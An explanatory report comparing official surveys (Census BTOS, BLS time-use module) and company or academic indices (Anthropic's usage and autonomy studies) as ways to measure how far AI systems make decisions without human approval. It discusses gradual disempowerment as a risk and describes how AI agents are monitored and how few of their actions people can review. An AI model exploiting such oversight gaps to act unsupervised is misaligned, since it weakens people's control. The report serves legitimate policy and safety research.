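# Official statistics or independent indices for tracking AI delegation: which to pursue first

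## What AI delegation is and who could count it

AI delegation happens when an AI system makes decisions that people used to make, without a person approving each one. Algorithms already choose which products an online shopper sees, place trades on financial markets and plan deliveries. Hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers could be delegated too. Some researchers worry that people could lose influence over their own institutions through many such handovers, none of them alarming by itself, and want to know how far this has gone. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking AI delegation. Government statistical agencies could produce the figures, and so could academics, companies or non-profits. Anyone with limited time and money has to choose which of these to pursue first.

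Much of the existing evidence is about AI adoption rather than delegation. A firm or person has adopted AI if they use it at all, whoever makes the decisions. For example, staff at an insurance broker might draft letters to customers with a chatbot, then read, correct and send them. At an online shop, an AI system might read refund requests and pay or refuse them without anyone reviewing individual cases. Both firms would say that they use AI, but only the shop has delegated a decision to it.

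Suppose the shop hires a supervisor who clicks "approve" on three hundred refunds an hour. A person now approves every case, so by the definition above the shop no longer delegates anything, yet the supervisor decides very little. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers people who act on an AI recommendation in a consequential matter with little checking or independent thought. This is closer to what people worry about but much harder to count, because a manager filling in a form knows whether somebody signs off each refund but not how much thought that person gives it.

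Shortlists cause a different problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that cuts forty possible suppliers to three has made most of the decision before the purchasing manager signs anything. A survey could still capture this, but only if its question writers think to treat the shortlist as a decision in its own right.

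### Why people want a count

Most discussion of harm from AI concerns accidents, in which a system misbehaves, or misuse by people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structural AI risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes institutions and incentives rather than from any single accident or misuse. Their example was Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended. This may have helped to widen the war, though historians still dispute it. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later used complex systems research to develop a fuller framework for such risks. Incident reports are of little use against structural harm because it may not involve a reportable incident.

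Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about one such harm, which could occur without any AI system plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. As AI replaces that participation, the dependence weakens, and so do people's deliberate means of influence, such as strikes, boycotts and votes. Competition drives the process, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that lets AI decide faster. Loss of influence in one area then spreads to others, because whoever holds economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

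Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the economy grows quickly and people stay well off in absolute terms while their part in economic decisions shrinks. The early stages could look like success because growth figures don't measure who makes those decisions.

They therefore ask for new measures. The economic ones would track what share of major corporate decisions AI systems primarily make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. They also suggest cultural and political measures, including the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

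The figure for corporate decisions comes closest to measuring delegation, but it is also the hardest to define. Someone has to settle what makes a decision "major", what "primarily" means when an AI system ranks the options and a director picks one, and how to count decisions. Unsupervised spending looks easier to measure, since money comes in units and a firm's payment records could in principle show whether a person authorised each purchase. AI's share of GDP would need a new line in the national accounts, and it still wouldn't measure delegation, because a law firm could spend heavily on AI that drafts documents and leave every decision with its partners. Kulveit and colleagues don't settle these definitions or say who should collect the figures.

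A high count would not prove the hypothesis either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can delegate and still keep their influence, provided they keep effective decision rights, have a replacement for the system, and can revise the arrangement through their institutions. A shop that could switch off its refund system and put two clerks back is in a different position from one that let its clerks go years ago and has forgotten how they handled refunds. A good statistic would also have to measure whether these conditions hold.

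### Measuring who can carry a decision

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, approach the problem through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their model is based on the decisive coalition, roughly a set of decision-makers who get their way whenever they agree. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive once any member leaves. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

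A five-person committee that votes by majority shows what these metrics would pick up. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three. If AI systems replace two of the people, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people, and three consist of one person and two AI systems. If the committee instead keeps all five people but an AI system chooses which proposals they vote on, metrics computed from the votes alone return to their starting values, although the committee may have lost more control than when two members were replaced. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate pathway from removing people from decisions and from giving AI systems a say in them.

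The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An absolute monarchy also fits that description, so we can learn little from the shape of the coalitions unless we know who is in them.

Few firms could answer survey questions about minimal coalitions. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests measures an organisation could record: how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and whether the AI system handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend than the level. But a falling override rate is ambiguous, because staff may have stopped paying attention or the system may have stopped making mistakes.

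### What the Census Bureau asks

One official survey already covers a topic close to AI delegation. In 2025–26 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) carried an AI supplement, a temporary block of extra questions added to an existing official survey. The main survey's adoption question is whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" over a two-week period. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI in a business function.

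The Bureau comes closest to measuring delegation when it asks whether, in the last six months, a business used AI to "perform a task previously done by an employee", to supplement or enhance an employee's task, or to introduce a new task. Firms can choose more than one answer. If a firm reports that AI replaced an employee's task, the Bureau then asks whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of such tasks.

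These questions do separate the broker from the shop, which the adoption question can't. They run into difficulty with the firms in between. Here is how four firms might answer:

| What the firm does | Uses AI? | Likely answer on tasks | Has it delegated a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff draft letters with AI and check them | Yes | Supplemented an employee's task | No |
| AI types up invoices that a clerk used to type | Yes | Performed an employee's task | No |
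| AI assesses refunds, and a supervisor considers and approves each one | Yes | Performed an employee's task | No |
| AI approves refunds and nobody reviews them | Yes | Performed an employee's task | Yes |

People can give a task to AI without giving up the decision, and they seem to prefer this. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, participants often described letting AI do substantial parts of an activity while they kept authority at the important points. A count of replaced tasks can't distinguish this arrangement from full delegation. The supplement has no items on who decides, who reviews the result or who can overrule it.

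The number of tasks is also a poor guide to how important they are. A bank that handed only its mortgage approvals to AI could truthfully answer "a small number". The omission is a little odd, because the Bureau's definition of AI lists decision-making first among its examples of what such systems do. Most of the other AI items concern headcount, training, the kinds of work staff do with AI, and why some firms avoid it. These are useful for studying jobs and the spread of the technology.

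The Bureau could try to close the gap with two questions, asking firms whether AI made any decisions without a person approving each case and who can reverse those decisions. But it is hard to get questions like these into an official survey in words that thousands of firms understand in the same way.

### Two routes to a figure

One route is to press government statistical agencies to track AI delegation. This would produce an official statistic, which is a figure that such an agency produces under published professional rules. The other route is to start with independent surveys, indices and usage reports from academics, companies or non-profits. An agency might later take over a successful independent measure, but somebody still has to decide which route to work on in the first year.

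People who favor official statistics usually argue first that a statistical agency is independent, because it has no AI product to sell. Companies that sell AI choose what to reveal. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the leading developers disclose their internal delegation voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics. Anthropic reports the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead", while OpenAI reports days of agent work per day of human work, and outsiders cannot convert the two to a common scale. Pistillo and colleagues want a government-backed reporting standard, which would help with a handful of AI developers but would not cover shops, banks or hospitals.

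Official statistics also have the advantage of broader coverage. The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of American businesses, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an independent attempt to measure how far users hand over their judgment, uses conversations with a single company's chatbot. The law also forbids the Bureau to publish answers in a way that could identify a business, so a firm might tell the Bureau things it would never tell a researcher or a journalist. But the survey is voluntary, and if the firms with the most to hide don't respond, the results will be biased even if the sample is carefully chosen.

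Supporters also expect legitimacy, meaning that governments and opponents will argue about what a number means without first arguing about whether to believe it. They expect continuity too, with the same question asked for years, which is very important for tracking a trend. But the Census Bureau has already changed its adoption question, broadening it in November 2025 from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Such a change creates a series break, which means that earlier and later figures are not comparable.

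The main argument for independent measures is that they are faster, which is plausible but not always true. The Census Bureau can't run its survey without approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, while a university team with a grant and a survey firm can start much sooner. But the Real-Time Population Survey, an independent survey of individuals, began asking about generative AI in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve, while the definition of AI in the Census questionnaire is dated October 2023.

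Academics' freedom to choose their own definitions may matter more. They can ask about rubber-stamping, shortlists or the power to overrule. If a question doesn't work, they can replace it the next month without breaking a series that anyone depends on. But each team can also define delegation differently, and then nobody can combine their results.

These advantages are of little use if the figures arrive too late. Publication lag is the time from drafting a question to publishing the first figures from it. Lead time is the time between a published warning and the point after which acting no longer helps. A long lag shortens lead time, and change can be quick. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. An AI developer is hardly a typical employer, and leading a piece of work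 isn't the same as deciding without approval. But if ordinary firms moved at even a quarter of that speed, an agency that took two years to add a question would publish its first figure after much of the change had happened.

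## Asking statistical agencies for AI questions: requests, results and time taken

The U.S. Census Bureau took 500 days to get its latest AI questions from a working draft to published results, even though it was adding them to an existing survey. That survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), has come out every two weeks since October 2022 and samples about 1.2 million businesses. The latest questions are its second AI supplement, and the Bureau published results from the first in March 2024. The second supplement contains the questions about replaced tasks that come closest to measuring AI delegation, so its history is a good guide to how long an official question on delegation might take.

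### From draft to results

| Date | What happened | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | The Bureau drafts questions for test interviews | – |
| 29 May 2025 | The White House budget office approves the survey | 157 |
| 20 June 2025 | Test interviews end | 22 |
| 23 July 2025 | The Bureau settles the final text | 33 |
| 17 November 2025 | Businesses start to receive the questions | 117 |
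| 8 February 2026 | Fieldwork ends | 83 |
| 7 May 2026 | The Bureau announces the results | 88 |

Fieldwork took only twelve weeks of this. The Bureau splits its sample into six panels and surveys a new one every two weeks until it has reached everybody once. The rest of the time went on approval, testing, preparation and processing.

The approval stage was the longest. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, federal agencies must consult the public about new questions and then get permission from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Bureau invited comments on 18 December 2024. Comments closed on 18 February 2025, according to *Proposed Revisions to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BOTS)*, a notice from The Census Project, a coalition of organisations that use census data. The Census Bureau's *Draft Core and Supplemental Content (cycle 2)* (2025), a revised questionnaire,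 followed three days later. A further 30-day comment period began on 31 March.

By then the Bureau's cognitive testing had been delayed. Cognitive testing, which means interviewing people to check that they understand a draft question as intended, also needs OMB's permission, and the Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes the request for it as "on hold". The Bureau therefore asked OMB to approve the survey with untested AI questions and promised to send the final wording later. OMB agreed on 29 May. The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) records that the Bureau finished two rounds of interviews by 20 June, less than twelve weeks after it had reported the hold.

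The Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) has a respondent go through the questionnaire aloud while an interviewer asks what each question means in the respondent's own words, which records they would look at, and whether they would need to ask a colleague. After the item on how many tasks AI has taken over, the interviewer asks what "a small number" means to the respondent. The interviewer ends by asking whether someone else at the company could have answered better. This last question would be especially important for delegation, because the owner of a small shop probably knows whether anyone reviews the refunds, but the person who fills in surveys at a bank may not know how it approves loans.

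Some of the questions changed a lot between December and July. In the December draft, firms could say that AI had performed employees' tasks or had created new tasks for employees, and a separate item asked whether employees used AI to assist with their work. By July the Bureau had combined the effects on tasks into a single question and added an option for AI that supplements or enhances a task an employee still performs. Most firms that use AI chose the new option, and the supplement's most quoted result depends on it.

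The Census Bureau had planned to publish the data early in 2026. It announced them on 7 May, in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), three months after the last businesses had answered. Answers to questions in the survey's permanent core come out much faster, because the Bureau publishes core results every two weeks. But the core has little room for new questions, and the Bureau cut it from 26 questions to 16 in its 2025 revision. It chooses new content based partly on how questions perform in testing and in the field, what data users want, and whether its other surveys collect something that would put the answers in context.

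A frequent survey can still be slow to add questions. The UK's Office for National Statistics runs its Business Insights and Conditions Survey every fortnight, the same frequency as the American survey, while Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects figures on firms' use of technology once a year. A question that narrowly misses a British round could in principle go into the next one two weeks later, but in the EU it would have to wait a year. Eurostat also has to agree its questions with national statistical offices, which takes time but lets people compare countries. The American survey's AI supplement still took more than a year, longer than the gap between two Eurostat rounds. That gap doesn't include the time Eurostat needs to draft and test its questions.

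### What the firms answered

About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, a response rate of around 10%. That is far more firms than most academic surveys could reach, so chance errors in the national figures should be small. Nonresponse is a bigger worry. The Bureau can adjust for the size and industry of firms that didn't respond, but it can't tell whether they use AI differently from similar firms that did. The figures could overstate AI use if enthusiasts are keener to answer questions about it, or understate it if firms that have automated their office work no longer have staff to answer surveys.

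The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and hardly changed among smaller ones. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. About 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 34% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail.

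*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in only one to three of the fifteen business functions the Bureau listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. The figure for strategy may not be a sign of gradual disempowerment, because it counts a director who asks a chatbot to tidy up a business plan as well as a firm that lets an AI system choose which markets to enter. The first use is probably more common, since 85% of firms whose staff use generative AI use it for writing or editing.

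The results on tasks are more useful. Of the firms that reported on how AI affected tasks, 66% used it only to supplement or enhance what employees do. At most 34% therefore used it to perform a task that an employee used to do, and the share is lower if some of those firms only introduced new tasks. Among firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number. AI delegation is probably less common than task replacement, since many replaced tasks involve no decision.

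These figures offer limited reassurance because they are shares of firms, so a café that plans its rota with AI counts as much as a national bank that lets AI approve mortgages. The question can also miss growth in delegation. For example, an online shop that opened last year might have used AI to decide refunds from its first day. Its owner could truthfully report a "new task" and no replaced ones, because no employee there ever decided refunds. If shops like this took business from older shops with human clerks, the share of refunds that AI decides would rise across the economy while no firm reported replacing anybody.

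The supplement also arrived in November 2025, just as the Census Bureau broke the series by broadening its adoption question. The Bureau says the old wording left out simple uses such as drafting emails. An insurance broker whose staff draft letters with a chatbot could have answered "no" in October and "yes" in December without changing how the office works. The break is easy to miss. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* still defines current use by the old wording in the note under its chart of AI use over time.

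The Bureau had good reason to change its question, because the old one missed most of what office workers do with AI. But the change shows that an official series can lose its continuity just when a technology is spreading fast. The Bureau's first question on adoption lasted about two years, so anyone who wants a long series on delegation would need wording that still makes sense after AI systems have changed.

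### What the agencies plan next

The Bureau is already revising the survey again. In September 2026 it opened another 30 days of public comment, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary by a workplace-training company. The Bureau wants to repeat the AI supplement with minor changes. It also wants to add three questions to the permanent core, only for businesses that say they use AI: whether they use generative AI, how AI has affected their total number of employees, and how it has affected new employees.

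The move to the core is the more important part of the plan. If OMB takes as long as it did in 2025, when approval came 59 days after the 30-day notice, it would approve the revision in early November 2026. The core questions could then go out before the end of the year, and first figures could appear around the turn of the year or soon after. The supplement results would take longer, coming out in May 2027 if the supplement again started in mid-November and fieldwork and processing took as long as last time. The Bureau is looking at ways to publish supplement data more than once a year, so some results might come out sooner.

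Of the three core questions, two are about headcount and one is about the use of generative AI. They would strengthen the figures on AI adoption and jobs, but none is about who makes decisions. According to Learn Laws, the Bureau is also considering other AI topics for later rounds, so anyone who wants a question on delegation has some reason to request one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official unemployment rate, is planning its own AI questions. They would form a module, a temporary block at the end of the American Time Use Survey (ATUS). The survey is unusual because it takes a diary, with an interviewer telephoning one person in a household and asking for everything they did the previous day, hour by hour. The BLS's *Proposed Information Collection ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026) opened two months of public comment on 10 July 2026.

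BLS wants to find out whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, how use differs between occupations and groups of people, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes the plan, under which BLS would ask the questions for two years from January 2027. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* reported that BLS still needed clearance from OMB in July.

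First results are unlikely before 2028. BLS publishes annual time-use estimates after each full year of collection, according to a notice circulated by the American Economic Association, and the first full year would end in December 2027. The first annual figures would therefore appear at least a year and a half after the July notice. Figures covering both years could not appear before 2029.

A diary could capture things that a business survey can't, such as the hour somebody spends planning a holiday and the help they get from a chatbot. But the more completely people delegate, the less they have to record. Someone who spends twenty minutes comparing insurance policies with an AI assistant can report that activity. If an AI agent renews the policy overnight without asking, its owner has spent no time on insurance and may not know about the renewal. BLS could ask directly whether an AI tool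 did anything on the respondent's behalf that they didn't approve first, but the module's four aims currently concern people's use of AI and their time.

Official figures on AI use are also coming from elsewhere. In August 2026, CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reported on new Census data about how much faster workers complete tasks with AI. These figures will help economists who study productivity, but a worker can save time by writing faster or by no longer checking what the AI system wrote, and only the second is relevant to delegation.

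The time-use plan could still be delayed. *Federal Government Shutdown*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), explains that the agency had to close or run with reduced staff from 1 October to 12 November 2025, which left the 2025 time-use survey without about six weeks of diaries. President Trump had dismissed the BLS commissioner that August. For the financial year 2027, BLS has requested about $40.5 million less than it received for 2026, a cut of nearly 6%. It has in the past turned down requests to expand the time-use survey because it lacked the money, and has suggested that people who want new questions sponsor a module instead. A group that wants to add a delegation question may therefore need to provide funding as well as make a case for the question.

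### Who asked, and what they got

People outside the agencies have lobbied for more federal data on AI, but mostly too late to affect the second supplement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised a letter from economists in September 2025. The Bureau had been asking firms about AI since October 2023. It had drafted the new supplement nine months before the letter and settled the final text on 23 July.

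In its request to OMB, the Census Bureau said it had added questions on employees' use of AI to the supplement because federal agencies, researchers and national media were strongly interested in the survey's AI data. It said these data were among its most requested products. Outsiders therefore seem to have influenced the supplement, mostly by using the existing data and telling the Bureau what else they needed. A public letter may carry more political weight, but it is a poor substitute for writing to the Bureau while the questions are still open.

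The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, used a formal comment period to request changes to a different Census survey, which combines seven older annual business surveys. The Bureau planned to drop a question about software spending. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (21 October 2025), the foundation asked the Bureau to keep that question and add one on AI spending. It also suggested trial questions that would split AI spending into categories such as chatbots, coding tools and AI agents, and supplied wording for them, with blanks for the dollar amounts.

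The foundation proposed to test the AI questions in 2026 and add them to the full survey by 2027. The Bureau then held another round of consultation, with comments due by 20 February 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN on the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026). Agencies normally hold these consultations, so the extra round is not evidence that the foundation had persuaded anyone. Even on the foundation's timetable, two years would pass between its comment and a full survey that includes AI spending.

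Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Under the bill, big companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the totals. Firms could not decline to answer, as they can with voluntary surveys. But they would still have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and a company that wants to look innovative may count differently from one that fears bad publicity. The bill had not become law by March 2026, when Warner and Hawley approached the agencies directly.

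That month they and seven other senators from both parties wrote to the Department of Labor, BLS and the Census Bureau. According to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*, they asked for AI supplements to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, and for AI questions in a long-running study that follows the same people through their working lives. They also wanted BLS to ask employers how many hires, job postings and layoffs result directly from their use of AI.

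The employer questions would be a big change to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the survey covers roughly 16,000 establishments and doesn't record occupations. The senators wanted it to add occupations and wages for people who are hired and people who leave. With a sample that size, BLS might get a usable national figure for layoffs linked to AI but would struggle to break it down by occupation.

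Four months after the senators wrote, BLS proposed its AI module for the time-use survey. The senators had asked for questions in three other surveys and hadn't mentioned that one. BLS justified the module by saying that no federal survey links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities, which sounds like an idea from people who work on time-use data. The letter may still have helped them, for example by making the cost easier to defend, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

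The Census Bureau's September proposal matches the senators' concerns better. They had drawn attention to AI's effect on people entering the labour market, and the Bureau then proposed a core question on how AI affects new employees. Since this was an additional comment period, the Bureau had probably first published its plans by early July. That would leave at most about four months for the letter to have prompted the question, which is possible, especially for a single item that extends an existing one. But the senators themselves wrote that recent reporting had increased interest in new entrants, and the Bureau's staff presumably read the same news, so press coverage could explain both the letter and the question.

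The agencies were already working on AI questions, and the campaigns may have had a small influence on some later choices. FedScoop reports that Warner and Senator Ted Budd introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have the Department of Labor publish aggregated workforce data. Political interest in AI and jobs is growing, so the campaigns could have more effect on the next round of questions than on the last.

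For AI delegation, what the campaigners asked for matters more than whether they succeeded. The foundation asked about money, and the senators asked about jobs, both in their letter and in the Clarity Act. Neither asked who makes decisions inside firms, whether a person approves those decisions, or who can reverse them. The foundation's item on AI agents comes nearest, but it would measure what firms spend on agents, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to know how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A firm could pay $20,000 a year for a purchasing agent that places $5 million of orders, and the foundation's question would capture only the $20,000.

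These campaigns never asked the agencies for a question on delegation, so the agencies' silence on it is little evidence of how they would respond to a request. The omission does suggest that the people with the most access to the agencies think of AI mainly as a matter of jobs and investment. A campaign on delegation would have to persuade those people or compete with them for space on the same questionnaires.

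It would also need a well-designed question. If the Bureau only asked whether AI made any decisions without a person approving each case, nearly every firm with an email account could correctly say yes because its provider filters out spam, so the answers would be almost useless. Beech complains that federal AI questions are often limited to yes or no and don't connect to what happens to workers. This question would be an extreme example of the first problem.

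A better version might borrow the Bureau's method for business functions and give firms a list of decisions about refunds, prices, loans, job applicants and suppliers. For each, firms could say whether a person makes the decision, approves what an AI system proposes, or doesn't review individual cases. This would take up more space on a questionnaire the Bureau has been trying to shorten, and cognitive testing might show that many respondents can't answer it. But it would distinguish the florist from the bank and give the Bureau something specific to test.

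The proposal doesn't include such a question, and the September comment period ends in early October 2026, so adding one would probably have to wait for a later revision. If the Bureau started drafting in October 2026 and again needed 500 days, it would publish the first figures in February 2028.

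## Company and academic measures of delegation available now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes several figures relevant to AI delegation. It draws most of them from records of how customers and its own staff use Claude rather than from questionnaires. Its Economic Index covers the work that people bring to Claude. A separate study looks at how closely people supervise agents, which are AI systems that can act by running code, sending messages or using other software. The R&D Automation Index covers Anthropic's own research. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looks at people who may rely on Claude too heavily, mostly in their personal lives.

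| Measure | What the researchers count | Out of what | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | Conversations in which a user hands Claude a task with little further input | A sample of conversations with Claude | Every few months since February 2025 |
| Agent autonomy study | Actions that a person approves or oversees | 998,481 actions by customers' agents, plus sessions with Anthropic's coding agent | Once, in February 2026 |
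| R&D Automation Index | Work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's AI research and development | First in September 2026, with regular updates planned |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions | 1.5 million consumer conversations | Once, for 12–19 December 2025 |

### Tasks and decisions

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into automation, where Claude does the task, and augmentation, where Claude and the user work on it together. The first edition put automation at 43% and augmentation at 57%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks for a complete task and adds little or nothing. This includes both a plain instruction to translate a document and a "feedback loop", such as asking Claude to edit an email and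 then to make it more casual.

By this rule, the insurance broker's staff could automate every letter without delegating anything, because they read each one before sending it. If a purchasing manager discusses suppliers with Claude for an hour and then picks the one it recommends, that would count as augmentation, though Claude may have influenced that choice far more than it influenced the broker's letters.

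The figures for Anthropic's API are more relevant because the API lets a firm's own software send requests to Claude, often with nobody reading the reply. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. The API figures would include both the online shop's refund system and a system that drafts a recommendation for a clerk. Anthropic may not be able to tell the two apart if the clerk works in software it can't see.

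The trend is hard to interpret. On Claude.ai, augmentation was 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation in the API data fell sharply over the same three months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows. The Decoder reports that coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, which changed the mix of work on each. The fall in automation is therefore poor evidence that firms took any decisions back from AI.

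Anthropic also rates Claude's autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself, from 1 to 5, based on Claude's answers to questions about each conversation. These ratings are a closer measure of delegation than the automated share, since a request for a website leaves Claude many more choices than a request for a translation. In the June edition, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat service and its agent Cowork.

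About two thirds of that gap came from people handing over the same tasks more completely. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same task contained a single instruction. Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model, so a firm could delegate more simply by moving its staff from a chat window to an agent. But the scale doesn't measure the stakes of a decision, so choosing the layout of a website could score as high as choosing whom to lay off.

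For the June edition, Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they use Claude, which a statistical agency would struggle to do. People who automated more said they learned as much from AI as other users did. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that delegating work to AI erodes skills, though Anthropic accepts that people can lose skills while they feel they are learning. The respondents are also an unusual group, since only 12% are women and roughly 30% work in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

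### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the closest of these measures to AI delegation because it tracks whether people approve an agent's actions. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

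These users still paid attention, interrupting Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong, and it argues against rules requiring approval of every action.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells agents and such rules would make them less convenient, but the argument is reasonable. A programmer who watches an agent and stops it twice may have more control than a supervisor who clicks "approve" on three hundred refunds an hour. But the evidence comes almost entirely from software development, where people can test the result before anyone uses it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

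For agents that other firms build on Claude, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending an email. It had Claude rate 998,481 of them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The remaining 27% is probably the closest published figure to a rate of AI delegation, but it could be too low or too high. When Anthropic checked the ratings, it found that Claude's ratings sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, which would make 27% too low. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it, which would make the figure too high. Anthropic also can't tell whether some actions were real, since an agent that appears to trade cryptocurrency, for example, may be running in a simulation.

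Counting tool calls also ignores how much each action matters. An agent that edits a file two hundred times adds two hundred calls, while one that rejects a mortgage application may add only one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so they supervised less where the agent probably had more to decide.

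### Delegation inside Anthropic

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers only the company's own research. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL4, the "leads" level, can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

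Anthropic says that it hands no research task over to AI completely, but the picture is very different for individual actions. Mint reports that in August a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Someone who approved one action every five seconds for a full working month would get through about 127,000. Approving a billion would take almost 8,000 people who did nothing else, so people can't have approved more than a fraction of these actions.

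Supervising whole tasks is difficult too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI publishes a similar ratio for its own research, in days. Even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and employees have started building tools to keep track of it. A person who supervises a task at AL4 might therefore read no more than a summary of it.

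Other companies' headline figures can measure something different. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to Tom's Hardware. If engineers do approve all of it, Google has delegated much of its code writing to AI while its engineers still make the decisions.

### Decisions in private life

*Who's in Charge?* covers decisions that business surveys leave out, such as whether to leave a partner. The researchers used a small Claude model to remove conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that Claude distorts what users believe, makes moral judgments for them, or takes over actions that depend on their values.

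The researchers tested the method by comparing the larger model's ratings with people's ratings. More than 95% of the paired ratings were within one level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model rating of "moderate" counts as agreement even when a person chose "severe".

The third risk is the closest to delegation. In severe cases, the user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life. This happened in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also found evidence in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, that users had acted against their own values. For example, some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted. Most people with such regrets presumably don't tell the chatbot, so the true figure is probably higher.

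These averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. If many programmers left Claude for another company's product, the averages would rise even though nobody had become more dependent on Claude.

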